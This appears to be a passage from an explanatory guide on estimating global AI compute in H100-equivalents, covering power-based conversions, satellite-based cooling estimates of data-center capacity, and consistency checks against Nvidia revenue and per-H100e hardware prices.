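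Published power figures often cover different equipment. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needed for 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts per H100e. An H100 is rated at 700 watts without its server, so the figure most likely covers only the chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a data center's total power draw as roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Dividing a data center's total power by 670 watts would therefore give about twice as many H100e as it can run.

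### How well outsiders can measure power

Companies rarely publish the power capacity of a site, so Epoch AI often estimates it from cooling equipment in satellite images. It counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and infers the IT power from that. At a Google site in Omaha, it estimated that seven cooling towers provided 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Further analysis suggested that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Standard Amazon data centers are harder to measure because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

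A factor of 1.4 is too wide to detect the 17% gap in the revenue check at any one site, but narrow enough to expose a factor-of-two error, such as using sparse speeds for one chip and dense speeds for another.

Compute estimates based on power also depend on the sales data. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from its estimates of what the owner bought in the previous quarter. The site's IT power is independent evidence, but the H100e count derived from it is only partly independent.

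Scaling these sites up to a world total would be circular. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It calculated that percentage by comparing the sites with its chip sales data, so dividing the sites' compute by 0.46 returns the sales-based total.

Lists of known clusters miss even more. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted about 461,000 deployed Hopper GPUs and 120,000 deployed Blackwell GPUs as of July 1, 2026. Together they equal less than 0.8 million H100e, about as much as Epoch AI estimates CoreWeave alone had six months earlier. A list like this can show that a projection is too low, but not that it is too high.

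Chip production also sets an upper limit on projected compute. Dean expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit growth in chip output to about 1.65 times a year. Epoch AI's *Downloads* has data on how much of the component supply AI chips use.

### Signs of a bad conversion

If a projection implies that Nvidia would be paid more than its reported revenue can plausibly support, the assumed compute share is usually too high. For example, a flat 65% compute share for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 implies that they would buy roughly $354 billion of Nvidia systems, of which Nvidia would receive about $283 billion. That is 72% of Nvidia's data center revenue at the recent annual rate, compared with the roughly 52% that these four companies provided in 2025.

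If a projection implies far more power than companies have built, that suggests the money has not become working chips, as at xAI, or the forecaster has overestimated the number of H100e. The comparison should allow for chips still waiting to be installed. If the implied power looks too high but the payment to Nvidia looks reasonable, the price per H100e is most likely wrong, because an error in that price changes the projected number of chips but not the projected payment.

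The price per H100e can also reveal an error by itself. A TPUv7 system, including its network, costs Google about $9,000–12,000 per H100e, the lowest price of any system considered here. If dividing AI hardware spending by projected H100e gives less than $9,000 for 2026, the forecaster has probably used a bare-chip price, a sparse speed, or a count of dies instead of packages. A company that buys mostly Nvidia hardware needs a higher threshold. For example, mistakenly doubling the speed of Microsoft's chips would lower its average price from $19,400 to $9,700 per H100e, which is above $9,000 but well below the $12,500–13,700 that even Vera Rubin systems cost.
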